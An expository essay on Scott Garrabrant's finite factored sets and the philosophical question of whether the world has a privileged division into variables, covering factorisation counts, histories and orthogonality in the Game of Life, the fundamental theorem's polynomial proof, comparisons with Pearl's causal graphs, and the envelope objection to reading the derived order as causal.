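# Whether the world has a unique factorisation into variables: finite factored sets and their critics

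## Possible worlds, variables and the question of uniqueness

People describe a situation by giving values to a list of variables, such as whether it is raining, whether the road is icy or whether the patient has a fever. Often a different list would do the same job. For example, a northing and an easting fix a point on a map, and so do a distance and a bearing from the town hall. Philosophers of science have long asked whether some lists are better than others, or even whether one is correct. The question matters in practice because, as Woodward (2015) points out in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, many methods of causal inference give different answers about the same system when the researcher changes the variables.

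The question has also had a mathematical form since 2021, when Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of artificial agents, published *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*. He starts from a bare set of possibilities, treats every way of dividing it as a variable, and tries to work out from probabilities alone which variables come before others. His short definitions make it possible to say exactly what "the same situation under different variables" means.

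### Worlds, partitions and factorisations

A *possible world* is one complete way things could be in the situation under discussion. Two coin tosses have four possible worlds. A *partition* divides the set of worlds into non-overlapping parts that together cover it. It serves as a variable, whose value is the part that contains the actual world, and as a question with one answer per part. For example, "Did the first coin land heads?" splits the four worlds into two pairs.

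A *factorisation* is a set of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that choosing one part from each always picks out exactly one world. These partitions are called *factors*, and a *finite factored set* is a finite set together with one factorisation of it. Requiring exactly one world rules out any set of questions for which some combination of answers fits more than one world or none.

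Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory in his *Alignment Newsletter*, illustrates the definition with a menu of six items and four questions about them.

| Item | Food type | Temperature | First letter | Number of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chai | drink | hot | C | 1 |
| sprite | drink | cold | S | 1 |
| lava cake | dessert | hot | L | 2 |
| strawberry sorbet | dessert | cold | S | 2 |
| lasagna | savoury | hot | L | 1 |
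| caesar salad | savoury | cold | C | 2 |

Food type and temperature together form a factorisation, because three food types and two temperatures give six combinations, and each combination matches exactly one item. First letter and number of words form another. First letter and temperature also give six combinations, but they do not form a factorisation, because "L" and "hot" match both lava cake and lasagna, while "L" and "cold" match nothing.

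Nothing in the set makes food type and temperature the real variables and spelling a by-product. Someone who knows the food type and temperature can work out the first letter (a hot drink begins with C, a cold dessert with S, and so on), but someone who knows the first letter and the number of words can also work out the food type. Either pair can be treated as basic and the other derived from it. Shah leaves the choice to the user's interests. For example, a waiter who wants to know whether an order goes in a glass will prefer food type and temperature.

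### Counting the factorisations

The smallest set with any real choice has four worlds, say 0, 1, 2 and 3. Garrabrant lists its four factorisations. One of them has a single factor, with each world in a part of its own. That is the question "which world is it?", and it divides the situation into nothing smaller. The others each combine two of these three partitions:

- low or high: {0, 1} and {2, 3}
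- even or odd: {0, 2} and {1, 3}
- outer or inner: {0, 3} and {1, 2}

The answers to any two of the three questions identify the world and so determine the third answer. Written in binary, the worlds are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first bit answers the low/high question, and the second answers the even/odd question. Their XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree, answers the outer/inner question. Binary notation starts from the first two questions, which is the only reason the third may look different in kind.

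The general count takes two steps. The first is to write the number of worlds, n, as a product of whole numbers greater than 1, ignoring order. These numbers will be the sizes of the factors. For example, 8 can be written as 8, 2 × 4 or 2 × 2 × 2. Mathematicians call such products multiplicative partitions, and OeisWiki's *Multiplicative partitions* tabulates them for n up to 12.

Each product corresponds to a grid with one axis per factor, and there are n! ways to place the worlds in its cells (n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). Many of these placements give the same factorisation. Reordering the m parts along an axis doesn't change the factorisation, so we divide by m! for every factor of size m. Exchanging two axes of equal length doesn't change it either, so we also divide by b! for each group of b factors of the same size. The number of factorisations is the sum of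 the results over all the products.

| Worlds | Sizes of the factors | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4! / 4! | 1 |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | 4! / (2! · 2! · 2!) | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6! / 6! | 1 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 6! / (2! · 3!) | 60 |
| 8 | 8 | 8! / 8! | 1 |
| 8 | 2 × 4 | 8! / (2! · 4!) | 840 |
| 8 | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8! / (2! · 2! · 2! · 3!) | 840 |

The totals are 4, 61 and 1,681, so the menu has 59 factorisations besides the two that Shah mentions. The numbers then rise steeply but unevenly. Twelve worlds have 13,638,241 factorisations, and sixteen worlds, the number that four coin tosses produce, have 181,880,899,201. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, the standard catalogue, did not contain the sequence, and he added it in April 2021. His entry, *The number of factorizations of an n-element set*, likens it to the Bell numbers, which count the partitions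 of a set.

When the number of worlds is prime, the count falls back to 1. Seven is not a product of smaller numbers, so a set of seven worlds has only the one-factor factorisation. Sets with no worlds or one world also have just one factorisation, but these are degenerate cases. With a single world, there is nothing for a variable to distinguish, so the factorisation has no factors.

For every other size, the bare set gives no reason to prefer one way of splitting it. If two factorisations have factors of the same sizes, some reshuffling of the worlds turns one into the other. A set has no structure beyond which worlds belong to it, and reshuffling doesn't change that. The one-factor factorisation does stand out because it is unique, but it doesn't split the set. So if the world has a privileged set of variables, something other than the list of possibilities must single it out.

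### Two things called a factorisation

The word "factorisation" also has a looser use, in which factorising a situation means dividing it into variables that may well depend on each other. In a finite factored set, distinct factors must be independent. Garrabrant himself uses the word in the looser sense when he discusses other people's theories, and he warns in a footnote that the shared word indicates no direct connection.

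The variables in a causal model can factorise a set of worlds even when the probability distribution does not fit that factorisation. For example, a model might contain two yes-or-no variables, rain and wet pavement, with rain as a cause of wetness. All four combinations are possible, so the variables factorise the set of four weather worlds. But Garrabrant counts a probability distribution as belonging to a factored set only if the probability of each world is the product of the probabilities of its parts, one from each factor. Suppose it rains with probability 0.3, and the pavement gets wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it does not. Wetness then has an overall probability of 0.34. The product rule would give "rain and wet" a probability of 0.3 × 0.34, about 0.10, but the true figure is 0.27.

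Shah explains that the theory handles this by replacing the two variables with three factors: whether it rained, whether the pavement would get wet if it rained, and whether it would get wet if it did not. These three can be independent of each other, with probabilities 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1. They generate eight worlds, two for each observable combination of weather and pavement condition. Wetness is still a variable, since it is a partition of the eight worlds, but it is no longer a factor.

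However, each of the eight worlds now specifies what would have happened to the pavement in the weather that did not occur. Shah presents this as the purpose of the construction, because it lets a reasoner change one factor, hold the others fixed and work out what follows. A reader who doubts that there are such counterfactual facts will think the looser description, with its two dependent variables, is more accurate.

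### Causal graphs and the variables they take as given

Judea Pearl's theory of causation begins with the looser kind of carving. Pearl, a computer scientist, represents causal structure with a *causal graph*, a set of given variables joined by arrows that run from direct causes to their effects and never form a loop. A distribution fits the graph if the joint probability is the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given the values of its direct causes.

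*D-separation* is a rule for determining from a graph's arrows whether two variables are independent, given the variables one already knows. Two variables are d-separated if the known variables block every path between them, where a path may follow arrows in either direction. Knowing B blocks a path in which B is a link in a chain (A → B → C) or a common cause (A ← B → C). Where two arrows collide at B (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless one knows B or some effect of B. The central theorem about causal graphs, as stated in *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), is that d-separation holds exactly when the variables are independent in every distribution that fits the graph.

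Causal inference from data works backwards from correlations to a causal graph. Suppose A and C are independent, both are correlated with B, and they become correlated with each other once B is known. Among graphs on those three variables, only A → B ← C fits. Pearl can therefore infer the direction of causation from correlations, without an experiment. This inference relies on two assumptions.

The probabilities must be in *general position*, which means that they contain no numerical coincidences and every independence reflects structure. (The matching condition for graphs goes by the name of faithfulness.) Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two fair coins. The first coin is independent of the XOR of the two, but only because the second coin is exactly fair. Give the second coin a 51% chance of one side and the independence disappears, whereas the two coins stay independent of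 each other whatever their biases. (The paper puts the 51% on the first coin, which breaks the independence between the XOR and the *second* coin. The moral is the same.)

The other assumption is causal sufficiency, which requires every common cause of two listed variables to be on the list. Without it, according to *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), infinitely many causal models, each with its own hidden variables, can explain a given distribution, and researchers cannot conclude anything definite about the causal structure unless they restrict the class of models.

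Garrabrant objects to an earlier step than either of these. Accounts of Pearl's method tend to emphasise the joint distribution, as if the conclusions followed from statistics alone. Garrabrant argues that assuming a given collection of variables does "quite a bit of work". The data then consist of both the statistics and a way of dividing the world into variables, and the method cannot test that division. His example is a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons, perhaps flawlessly, with the wrong variables.

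Dropping the list and admitting every partition of the worlds as a variable would not repair this inside Pearl's theory. Four worlds have only fifteen partitions, so the number of variables is manageable, but many of them are functions of one another, and causal graphs handle such variables badly. Garrabrant and colleagues show why with a list of measurements X, their mean Y, and a third variable Z that equals Y plus random noise. Z is independent of X given Y, and also independent of Y given X, since Y can be computed from X. Yet Z depends on X and Y taken together. D-separation excludes this pattern, because if Z is separated from X given Y, and from Y given X, then it must be separated from both at once. So no graph on these variables gets all their independences right.

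Finite factored sets are meant to fill this gap. They replace the arrows with comparisons between the sets of factors that different variables depend on, and these comparisons can be made for any partition. They can also express everything a graph can. The 2024 paper converts any causal graph into a factored space by the method used in the wet pavement example. It gives each variable one factor for every combination of values its direct causes can take, so a variable with three yes-or-no causes receives eight. The reverse conversion is not always possible. One of the main disputes about Garrabrant's theory is whether it removes the need for a given division of the world into variables or moves that need somewhere less visible.

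### What could privilege one factorisation

Probabilities are the obvious candidate for choosing between factorisations. If worlds 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12, the low/high and even/odd questions are independent. The chance of low is 0.7 and the chance of even is 0.6, and their product is 0.42, the probability of world 0. The outer/inner question is not independent of either. The distribution therefore fits only one of the three ways to factor the set into two binary variables. If each world had a probability of 0.25, it would fit all three. Even a distribution in general position may not settle the factorisation, because the factored set may contain more worlds than anyone can observe, as in the pavement example. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that every distribution has a trivial one-factor model and may have many others.

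Dynamics might also favour one factorisation, depending on the rule. Suppose the four worlds are states of a machine that sends 0 and 1 to 0, and 2 and 3 to 2. The low/high variable never changes and the even/odd variable always becomes even, so each evolves independently of the other. The outer/inner variable's current value doesn't determine its next one, because 0 stays at 0, which is outer, while 3 goes to 2, which is inner. If a variable's next value ought to depend only on its current value, this machine has one good pair, low/high and even/odd. But in a machine that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, all three variables meet this condition, so the dynamics don't favour any pair.

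A third candidate is intervention, the manipulation of one variable to see what happens to others. Woodward has developed this idea the furthest. In *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, Rice (2024) sets out seven of Woodward's criteria for choosing variables. It should be clear what manipulating each variable would mean, the manipulation should have unambiguous effects, and it should be possible in principle whatever values the other variables take. Ideally, the variables should also satisfy the standard screening-off relations of causal graphs, allow relationships as near to deterministic as possible, and stay in stable relationships when background conditions change. Finally, their graph should accurately represent the causal dependencies.

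The demand for separate manipulation resembles the definition of a factorisation, which requires every combination of values to be possible. This demand would rule out modelling the menu by first letter and temperature, since the menu has no cold dish beginning with "L", but it would not choose between the 60 factorisations that pass. The criterion of an accurate graph helps less than it seems to, because it presupposes a fact about the dependencies before anyone has fixed the variables.

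What counts as a clear manipulation is disputed. Dong argues in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that it depends on whether the effect under study is clearly defined and whether the manipulation is a suitable way of identifying that effect. On this account, the test depends partly on what the investigator wants to know.

Woodward explicitly treats variable choice as a matter of means and ends, with causal explanation as the end. Rice replies that science has many other ends, and that philosophers analyse even explanation in incompatible ways, so the criteria for choosing variables multiply. He would give priority to what he calls the "tyranny of availability", the fact that scientists choose among the variables that their measurements, data and mathematical techniques allow them to use. Rice therefore takes success with a set of variables as weak evidence that they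 are the most natural ones, since they may only be the most natural of those the modeller could handle.

### Three positions

Some philosophers hold that one division of the world into variables is privileged and that inquiry aims to find it. This view is attractive because it explains why some variables keep working in new circumstances where gerrymandered ones fail. David Lewis and Theodore Sider tied the privileged properties to a final or most fundamental physics. Robert Batterman argues instead that certain quantities at the scale between atoms and bulk matter are natural kinds. He relies on the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which links a system's spontaneous jitter to its response when disturbed. Rice objects that nobody has the final physics to consult, and that the theorem Batterman uses doesn't help in fields that have nothing similar. Both objections concern what scientists can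 find out, so neither rules out a privileged division.

Garrabrant instead adopts *variable non-realism*, the view that a variable is nothing beyond the information it carries. If two variables divide the worlds in the same way, they are one variable with two names. The XOR of two bits is as legitimate a variable as the bits themselves. Labels therefore don't privilege any variable, but factorisations are still not all equal, because probabilities can show that some variables depend on fewer factors than others. Garrabrant hopes to use this to distinguish a natural concept like "blue" from a contrived one like Nelson Goodman's "grue".

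Variable non-realism cannot express some causal asymmetries that most people would recognise. If a switch and a lamp matched in every possible world, most people would still say that the switch controls the lamp and not the reverse. Pearl's graphs can express this because they allow two nodes with the same information in different places. For a variable non-realist, the switch and the lamp are a single variable, and the asymmetry appears only if the set also includes worlds where the bulb has blown. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether one thinks an asymmetry that shows up in no possible world is worth representing.

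The remaining view is that several factorisations coexist, each correct in its own terms. The best evidence for it is a 2007 result by Peter Spirtes, who described one causal system equivalently with two different sets of variables, linked by a translation that does more than rename them. In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends the result to linear structural equation models, which are widely used in the social sciences, and examines how far interventions or a preference for simplicity could decide between such sets of variables. He takes Spirtes's result to suggest that there is no "correct" set of causal variables.

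If the world has no unique factorisation into variables, claims about causes may need the qualification "relative to these variables". Woodward's first definition of causation included this qualification, but he later removed it from his most general notion of cause, presumably to preserve the intuition that causal relations are objective. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the qualification.

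*Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) compares two logically equivalent models of a faulty doorbell, which differ only in that one has an extra variable for the conjunction of two others. Under one standard definition of an actual cause, adding this variable changes whether a particular event counts as having caused the fault. Someone who believes in privileged variables has to say that one of the models is wrong, and then find a flaw in it other than its verdict on the cause. A pluralist can accept both verdicts, each relative to its model's variables, but then has to tell an engineer which one to act on.

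## The Game of Life and what a factorisation determines

The choice of factorisation determines, among other things, which variables come before others and which are unrelated. Garrabrant's main example is the Game of Life, which John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on an infinite grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. The starting pattern therefore determines every later pattern.

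### One factor for each starting cell

Garrabrant presented the example in a talk, transcribed in *Finite Factored Sets* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He makes the game finite by starting from a square board with rows and columns numbered from −n to n, which has (2n + 1)² cells. The next state of a cell on the edge depends on cells outside the board, whose states are unknown, so Garrabrant drops the outermost ring of cells at every step. After n steps, only the middle cell remains.

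A possible world in this example is one complete run of the game on the shrinking board. Each starting board produces exactly one run, so there are 2 to the power (2n + 1)² worlds, one for each starting board. A 3 × 3 board gives 512 worlds, and a 5 × 5 board gives 33,554,432.

The factorisation has one factor for each cell, which records whether that cell was alive at time 0. Every combination of values gives exactly one starting board and therefore exactly one run, as the definition of a factorisation requires. A cell's state at a later time is also a variable, since it divides the runs into two groups, but it is not one of the factors.

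### Histories

A set of factors is sufficient for a variable X if any two worlds that agree on all those factors also agree on X. The *history* of X is the smallest sufficient set.

A cell's state at time 1 depends on the starting states of all nine cells in the 3 × 3 square around it, and on no others. If exactly two neighbours start alive, the cell's own starting state determines whether it is alive at time 1. If the cell starts dead and exactly two of any seven neighbours start alive, the state of the eighth determines whether the cell comes to life. The history of the cell's state at time 1 therefore has nine factors.

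A factor belongs to the history of X if at least one pair of worlds differs only in that factor and has different values of X. For example, changing one particular neighbour makes no difference to the cell at time 1 on more than half of all starting boards, but that neighbour is still in the cell's history.

A cell at time 2 depends on nine cells at time 1, each of which depends on its own 3 × 3 square of starting cells. Together these squares cover a 5 × 5 square of 25 starting cells. For a cell at time t, the square has (2t + 1)² starting cells, which is 49 at time 3. Showing that every starting cell inside the square can affect the later cell is harder than showing that none outside it can, because the effect of a distant corner has to survive every step. Garrabrant says he built small patterns in the game to check that it can.

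The definition assumes that there is a single smallest sufficient set, which isn't true of every collection of questions. For example, we can ask three questions about two bits: what is the first bit, what is the second, and what is their XOR? The third question is sufficient to determine the XOR, and so are the first two together. These two sets share no questions, and neither would be sufficient with a question removed, so there is no single smallest set. But the three questions are not a factorisation, because some combinations of answers are impossible.

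In a factorisation, if two sets of factors, C and D, are each sufficient to determine the value of a variable X, then the factors they share are also sufficient. Garrabrant proves this with composite worlds that he calls chimeras. Suppose two worlds, s and t, agree on the factors that C and D share. A third world has the values of s for every factor in C and the values of t for all the others. This world exists because every combination of factor values corresponds to a world. It agrees with s on C, so it has the same value of X as s. It also agrees with t on D, because s and t agree on the shared factors, so it has the same value of X as t. Hence s and t have the same value of X, which shows that the shared factors are sufficient.

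The complete set of factors is always sufficient, because it identifies the world. A finite factored set has only finitely many sets of factors, so the factors common to all the sufficient sets form the history. With infinitely many factors, this can fail.

### Before and orthogonal

X is *before* Y when every factor in the history of X is also in the history of Y. It is strictly before Y when Y's history also has factors that X's lacks. X and Y are *orthogonal* when their histories share no factor.

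For the cells of the game, we apply these definitions by comparing their squares. A cell at time t is strictly before a cell at a later time u if the first cell's square fits inside the second's, which happens when the cells are at most u − t rows and u − t columns apart. Two different cells at the same time have squares of equal size in different places, so neither is before the other.

Cells at times t and u are orthogonal if they are more than t + u rows or columns apart. For example, two cells in the same row at time 1 are orthogonal if at least two columns separate them. With only one column between them, their squares overlap in three starting cells.

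Garrabrant compares histories to past light cones in physics. An event's past light cone is the region from which a signal could have reached it. If one event could have influenced another, its cone lies inside the other's. In the Game of Life, influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so the square regions of the starting board are like slices through such cones.

However, the definition of "before" doesn't refer to time. The variable "at least one of the nine starting cells in a 3 × 3 square is alive" concerns only time 0, but its history contains all nine factors, as does the history of the middle cell at time 1. Each of these two variables is therefore before the other, though neither is strictly before. The order tracks dependence on factors, and whether it should be called causal is a further question.

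Garrabrant also shows that "before" can be defined without mentioning histories. X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. This works because any factor in X's history but not in Y's is itself a variable that is orthogonal to Y but not to X. So to show that one cell is not before another, it is enough to find a starting cell that can affect the first but not the second. Garrabrant thinks this way of understanding time is natural and would make sense outside his framework.

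### What changes when one learns something

New information can make two variables orthogonal. Suppose two cells at time 1 are two columns and one row apart. Each depends on a three-by-three square of starting cells, and the two squares share two cells, so the later cells are not orthogonal. If we learn the states of the two shared cells, each later cell depends only on the other seven cells in its square. These two groups of seven don't overlap, so the later cells are orthogonal given what we learned.

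Learning something can also make orthogonal variables informative about one another. The starting states of a cell and its eight neighbours are orthogonal. But suppose we learn that the cell is alive at time 1. If we then find out that it started dead and that three particular neighbours started alive, we know that the other five started dead.

To cover both cases, Garrabrant defines the *conditional history* of X given E, where E is the set of worlds that remain possible after one has learned something. It is the smallest set of factors H that meets two conditions:

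- Any two worlds in E that agree on every factor in H also agree on X.
- If we take any two worlds in E, and combine the values of the first for the factors in H with the values of the second for all the other factors, the resulting world is also in E.

The first condition is the old definition restricted to the remaining worlds. The second, which doesn't involve X, requires that what we have learned not link the factors in H to those outside it. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) calls this the rectangle condition, because E must consist of every combination of a permitted setting of the factors in H with a permitted setting of the rest.

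In the talk, Garrabrant declined to give an intuition for the second condition and asked the audience to judge it by its consequences. A two-bit example shows why he needs it. Let the factors be the two bits, and suppose we learn that they agree, so only the worlds 00 and 11 remain. The table shows the result of testing each possible conditional history of the first bit.

| Factors in H | Do they fix the first bit? | Do mixtures of 00 and 11 stay within the set? |
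|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes |
| first bit | yes | no |
| second bit | yes | no |
| both bits | yes | yes |

With only the first bit in H, we can take the first bit from 00 and the second from 11, which gives 01, which we have ruled out. The same happens with only the second bit in H. So the conditional history of the first bit consists of both factors, and so does that of the second, by the same reasoning. The bits were orthogonal before we learned that they agree, but they are not orthogonal given that they do.

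Without the second condition, the definition would fail here because there would be no smallest sufficient set. The set containing only the first bit would be sufficient, and so would the set containing only the second, but their intersection is empty, and the empty set is not sufficient.

The second condition also makes conditional histories harder to work with. Adding factors to a set that is sufficient in the ordinary sense never makes it insufficient, but with conditioning it can. Suppose there are three bits and we learn that the first two agree. The third bit alone meets both conditions for fixing its own value, but the first and third together don't, because that set includes the first bit without the second.

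Two variables are orthogonal given E if their conditional histories given E share no factor. They are orthogonal given a variable Z if they are orthogonal given every possible value of Z. In the two-bit example, the bits are not orthogonal given their XOR, since they fail the test when the XOR is 0. (They fail it when the XOR is 1 as well.)

### The fundamental theorem

These definitions do not involve probability, but Garrabrant connects them to it through what he calls the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets. The theorem concerns the probability distributions that fit a factorisation according to the product rule from the rain and pavement example. In the Game of Life, under such a distribution, each starting cell is alive with its own probability, independently of the others.

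The theorem states that X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when they are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the factorisation. That is, for every such distribution P and all values x, y and z,

P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z).

Dividing both sides by P(z)² gives the usual definition of conditional independence, but the undivided form avoids division by zero when z has probability zero. Garrabrant and colleagues split the theorem into soundness and completeness. Soundness means that orthogonal variables are independent in every fitting distribution. Completeness is the converse, that variables independent in all of these distributions are orthogonal.

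Orthogonal variables must be independent in every fitting distribution. If all the starting cells are certain to be dead, then all variables in the game are independent, even those with identical histories, because their values are certain too. So independence in one fitting distribution doesn't prove that two variables are orthogonal, but dependence in one proves that they are not. Inferring orthogonality from a single distribution requires assuming that the distribution is in general position.

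Garrabrant proves the theorem by turning events into polynomials. He gives every part of every factor its own letter. For two bits, a₀ and a₁ stand for the two values of the first bit, and b₀ and b₁ for those of the second. The world 01 becomes the product a₀b₁, and an event becomes the sum of its worlds' products. If we replace the letters with the probabilities of the parts, the polynomial gives the probability of the event.

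The polynomial for "the first bit is 0" is a₀b₀ + a₀b₁, which equals a₀(b₀ + b₁). The polynomial for "the bits agree" is a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, which isn't a product of simpler polynomials. This difference corresponds exactly to the second condition on conditional histories. An event's polynomial is a product of two polynomials with no letters in common if and only if the factors split into two groups whose values we can mix without leaving the event.

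Suppose now that X and Y are orthogonal given the value z. Then we can sort the factors into two groups, with the conditional history of X in one and that of Y in the other, and the polynomial for z is a product A × B with one term for each group. Adding the information that X has the value x changes only the first term, say to A′. Adding the information that Y has the value y changes only the second, to B′. The four events in the theorem then have these polynomials:

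| Event | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| z | A × B |
| x and z | A′ × B |
| y and z | A × B′ |
| x and y and z | A′ × B′ |

Both sides of the equation come to A × A′ × B × B′, so it holds whatever the probabilities are. This proves soundness.

To prove completeness, suppose the equation holds in every fitting distribution. Then the polynomials on its two sides agree for all positive values of the letters, because we can rescale any positive values into probabilities, and so they are the same polynomial. Now suppose, for contradiction, that some factor belongs to the conditional histories of both X and Y given z. One of the irreducible pieces of the polynomial for z contains the letters of that factor. For any values x and y, this piece divides the product of the polynomials for "x and z" and "y and z", and since it is irreducible, it must divide one of the two. It therefore divides the polynomial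 for "x and z" for every value x, or the polynomial for "y and z" for every value y. In the first case, the factors in that piece have no bearing on X once we know z, and in the second they have no bearing on Y. Either case contradicts the assumption that the factor is in both conditional histories.

In the two-bit example, take z to be "the bits agree", x to be "the first bit is 0" and y to be "the second bit is 1". These three can't all be true, so the right-hand side of the equation is zero. The left-hand side is a₀b₀ × a₁b₁, which is positive unless one of the bits is certain. The bits are therefore dependent given that they agree, as their conditional histories imply.

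The proof relies on the fact that polynomials, like whole numbers, factor uniquely into irreducible pieces. This doesn't give the set of worlds a unique factorisation, because the letters in the polynomials come from factors that somebody has already chosen. With different factors, the same event has a different polynomial, and the theorem is about a different family of distributions.

### Rules for reasoning about orthogonality

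Conditional orthogonality satisfies five general rules, which Garrabrant adapts from the theory of causal graphs. In the table, X ⊥ Y | Z means X and Y are orthogonal given Z, and (Y, W) is the variable whose value is the pair of values of Y and W.

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | X ⊥ Y \| Z | Y ⊥ X \| Z |
| Decomposition | X ⊥ (Y, W) \| Z | X ⊥ Y \| Z and X ⊥ W \| Z |
| Weak union | X ⊥ (Y, W) \| Z | X ⊥ Y \| (Z, W) |
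| Contraction | X ⊥ Y \| Z and X ⊥ W \| (Z, Y) | X ⊥ (Y, W) \| Z |
| Composition | X ⊥ Y \| Z and X ⊥ W \| Z | X ⊥ (Y, W) \| Z |

The first four are the semigraphoid axioms, and together with composition they make a *compositional semigraphoid*. Composition is the least obvious, because independence in a single distribution doesn't always satisfy it. For example, if two fair bits are independent, the first is independent of the second and of their XOR, but the second bit and the XOR together determine the first. Orthogonality does satisfy composition, because the history of (Y, W) is the union of the histories of Y and W, so if the history of X shares no factor with either one, it shares none with their union.

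Causal graphs obey one more rule, the fifth graphoid axiom, usually called intersection. If X ⊥ Y | (Z, W) and X ⊥ W | (Z, Y), then X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z. Finite factored sets break this rule when Y and W determine each other. For example, let Y be the temperature in Celsius, W the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and X whether a puddle freezes. Once we know either reading, we learn nothing more about the puddle from the other, so the rule would wrongly imply that freezing is independent of temperature.

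This rule caused trouble for causal graphs in the earlier example of a list of measurements and its mean. Garrabrant argues that nobody should have wanted the rule, because it doesn't work well when some variables are functions of others. A defender of causal graphs can fairly reply that the rule is harmless if one chooses variables that don't determine one another, but then the method again depends on a good choice of variables.

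### Where the factorisation came from

After the Game of Life example, the mathematician David Spivak asked how Garrabrant could claim to understand the factorisation structure of such an enormous set, since working it out looked to him like a "gigantic computation". According to MIRI's transcript, Garrabrant replied that he had defined the factorisation, and that otherwise there would be an "obnoxious number of factorizations" to choose from. He had then worked out the histories by asking what one would need to know to compute the state of each cell.

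Even for the 3 × 3 board, the counting method for factorisations gives 512! / (2⁹ × 9!) ways to factorise the 512 worlds into nine yes-or-no factors, a number with 1,159 digits. Only one of them is the factorisation into starting cells.

A different factorisation gives different results. For two neighbouring starting cells, a and b, we can keep the factor for a but replace the factor for b with whether a and b are in the same state. Every combination of values still determines exactly one starting board, so this is a factorisation. But the history of b now contains two factors, the state of a and whether the two match. This makes a strictly before b, although both are states at time 0, and the two cells are no longer orthogonal. A cell at time 1 with b but not a in its 3 × 3 square now has ten factors in its history instead of nine.

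One could defend the original factorisation by arguing that the rules of the game are local in it. Each later cell depends on a small square of factors, whereas under a random factorisation it would almost certainly depend on all of them. This is a good reason to prefer the starting cells as factors, but it comes from the game's dynamics, and Garrabrant's definitions and theorem apply equally well to the alternatives.

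Locality doesn't always pick out a single factorisation, though. Some games of this type have reversible rules, so the last board determines the first. On a finite board that wraps around at the edges, the cells of the last board would then also form a factorisation, and the reversed rules would be local in it. If each starting cell depended on several cells of the last board, those last cells would be strictly before it, and the derived order would be the reverse of the order in time. This can't happen in the Game of Life because its rules lose information. For example, an empty board and a board with a single live cell both lead to an empty board, so the last board doesn't determine the first.

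## Alice, Bob and the envelopes: whether the derived order is causal

Someone can accept a factorisation and still doubt that the order derived from it has anything to do with causes. In 2021, in the online discussion of Garrabrant's talk, a commenter who writes as cousin_it raised this doubt with a story about envelopes, each with a number inside. Alice ends up knowing three of the numbers. Bob ends up knowing ten, including Alice's three. This can come about in several ways:

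- Alice looks into three envelopes, Bob looks into ten, and they never speak.
- Alice looks into three envelopes and tells Bob what she saw, and he then looks into seven more.
- Bob looks into ten envelopes and tells Alice what is in three of them.

Let the ten numbers be the factors. In every version, the history of Alice's knowledge has three factors, and the history of Bob's has the same three and seven more. Alice's knowledge is therefore strictly before Bob's each time. But she influences him in only one version, and in another he influences her. cousin_it concluded that "before" is less a causal relation than a matter of depending on "fewer basic facts". (Fewer isn't quite enough. Somebody who reads only an eleventh envelope depends on a single fact, but it isn't one of Bob's, so that person's knowledge isn't before his.)

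### What changes if people make mistakes

The objection was a reply to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who had just called history the most natural way to recover something like causal structure from these models. Christiano agreed that "causal" wasn't quite the right word, but he thought the order might still capture everything we should care about in causality. If Alice reads perfectly in every possible world, he argued, nobody can change what she knows without changing what is in the envelopes. And the contents of three envelopes seem to be upstream of the contents of all ten. If she can make mistakes, her knowledge also depends on those mistakes, and the theory no longer automatically puts it before Bob's.

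We can check how much this helps by letting both people misread or mishear in each version, and treating each possible mistake as a further factor.

| Version | History of Alice's knowledge | History of Bob's knowledge | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never speak | 3 numbers, Alice's mistakes | 10 numbers, Bob's mistakes | neither is before the other |
| Alice tells Bob | 3 numbers, Alice's mistakes | 10 numbers, Alice's mistakes, Bob's mistakes | Alice is strictly before Bob |
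| Bob tells Alice | 3 numbers, Bob's mistakes about those 3, Alice's mistakes | 10 numbers, all of Bob's mistakes | neither is before the other |

Now the theory puts Alice before Bob only when she informs him, which is what most people would want. But it doesn't put Bob before Alice when he informs her, because he also knows seven numbers that he didn't pass on. Only the part of his knowledge that concerns her three envelopes comes before hers.

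*From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets* (J Bostock, 2024) describes the general problem that a cause isn't before its effect, in Garrabrant's sense, if some of the detail in the cause makes no difference to the effect. Measurements nearly always have such detail. A thermometer's error doesn't affect whether a puddle freezes, so the thermometer's reading isn't before the freezing, even if the true temperature is.

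### What Garrabrant conceded

cousin_it still found it confusing to read "before" as causality, and changed the story to show why. Alice looks into three ordinary envelopes and a special one. She tells Bob the three ordinary numbers, and he looks into seven more envelopes. Her knowledge isn't before his, because its history includes the special number. Later she forgets the special number, as she was always going to, and from then on her knowledge is before Bob's. By forgetting something, she seems to have travelled back in time.

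Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was one reason he speaks of time rather than causality. He still defended the order, which in his view relates the information in Alice's knowledge to the information in Bob's, with nothing more to say about their knowledge as a physical thing. In the original story, Bob knows everything Alice knows, so "Alice is before Bob" is the same claim as "Alice is before Alice and Bob together", which sounds much less odd.

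On the same view, Alice's knowledge with the special number and her knowledge without it are different variables, each with a fixed place in the order, so there is no time travel. But what Alice knows after forgetting still comes before, in the derived order, what Bob knew at an earlier time. Garrabrant accepted that his order disagrees with physical time here.

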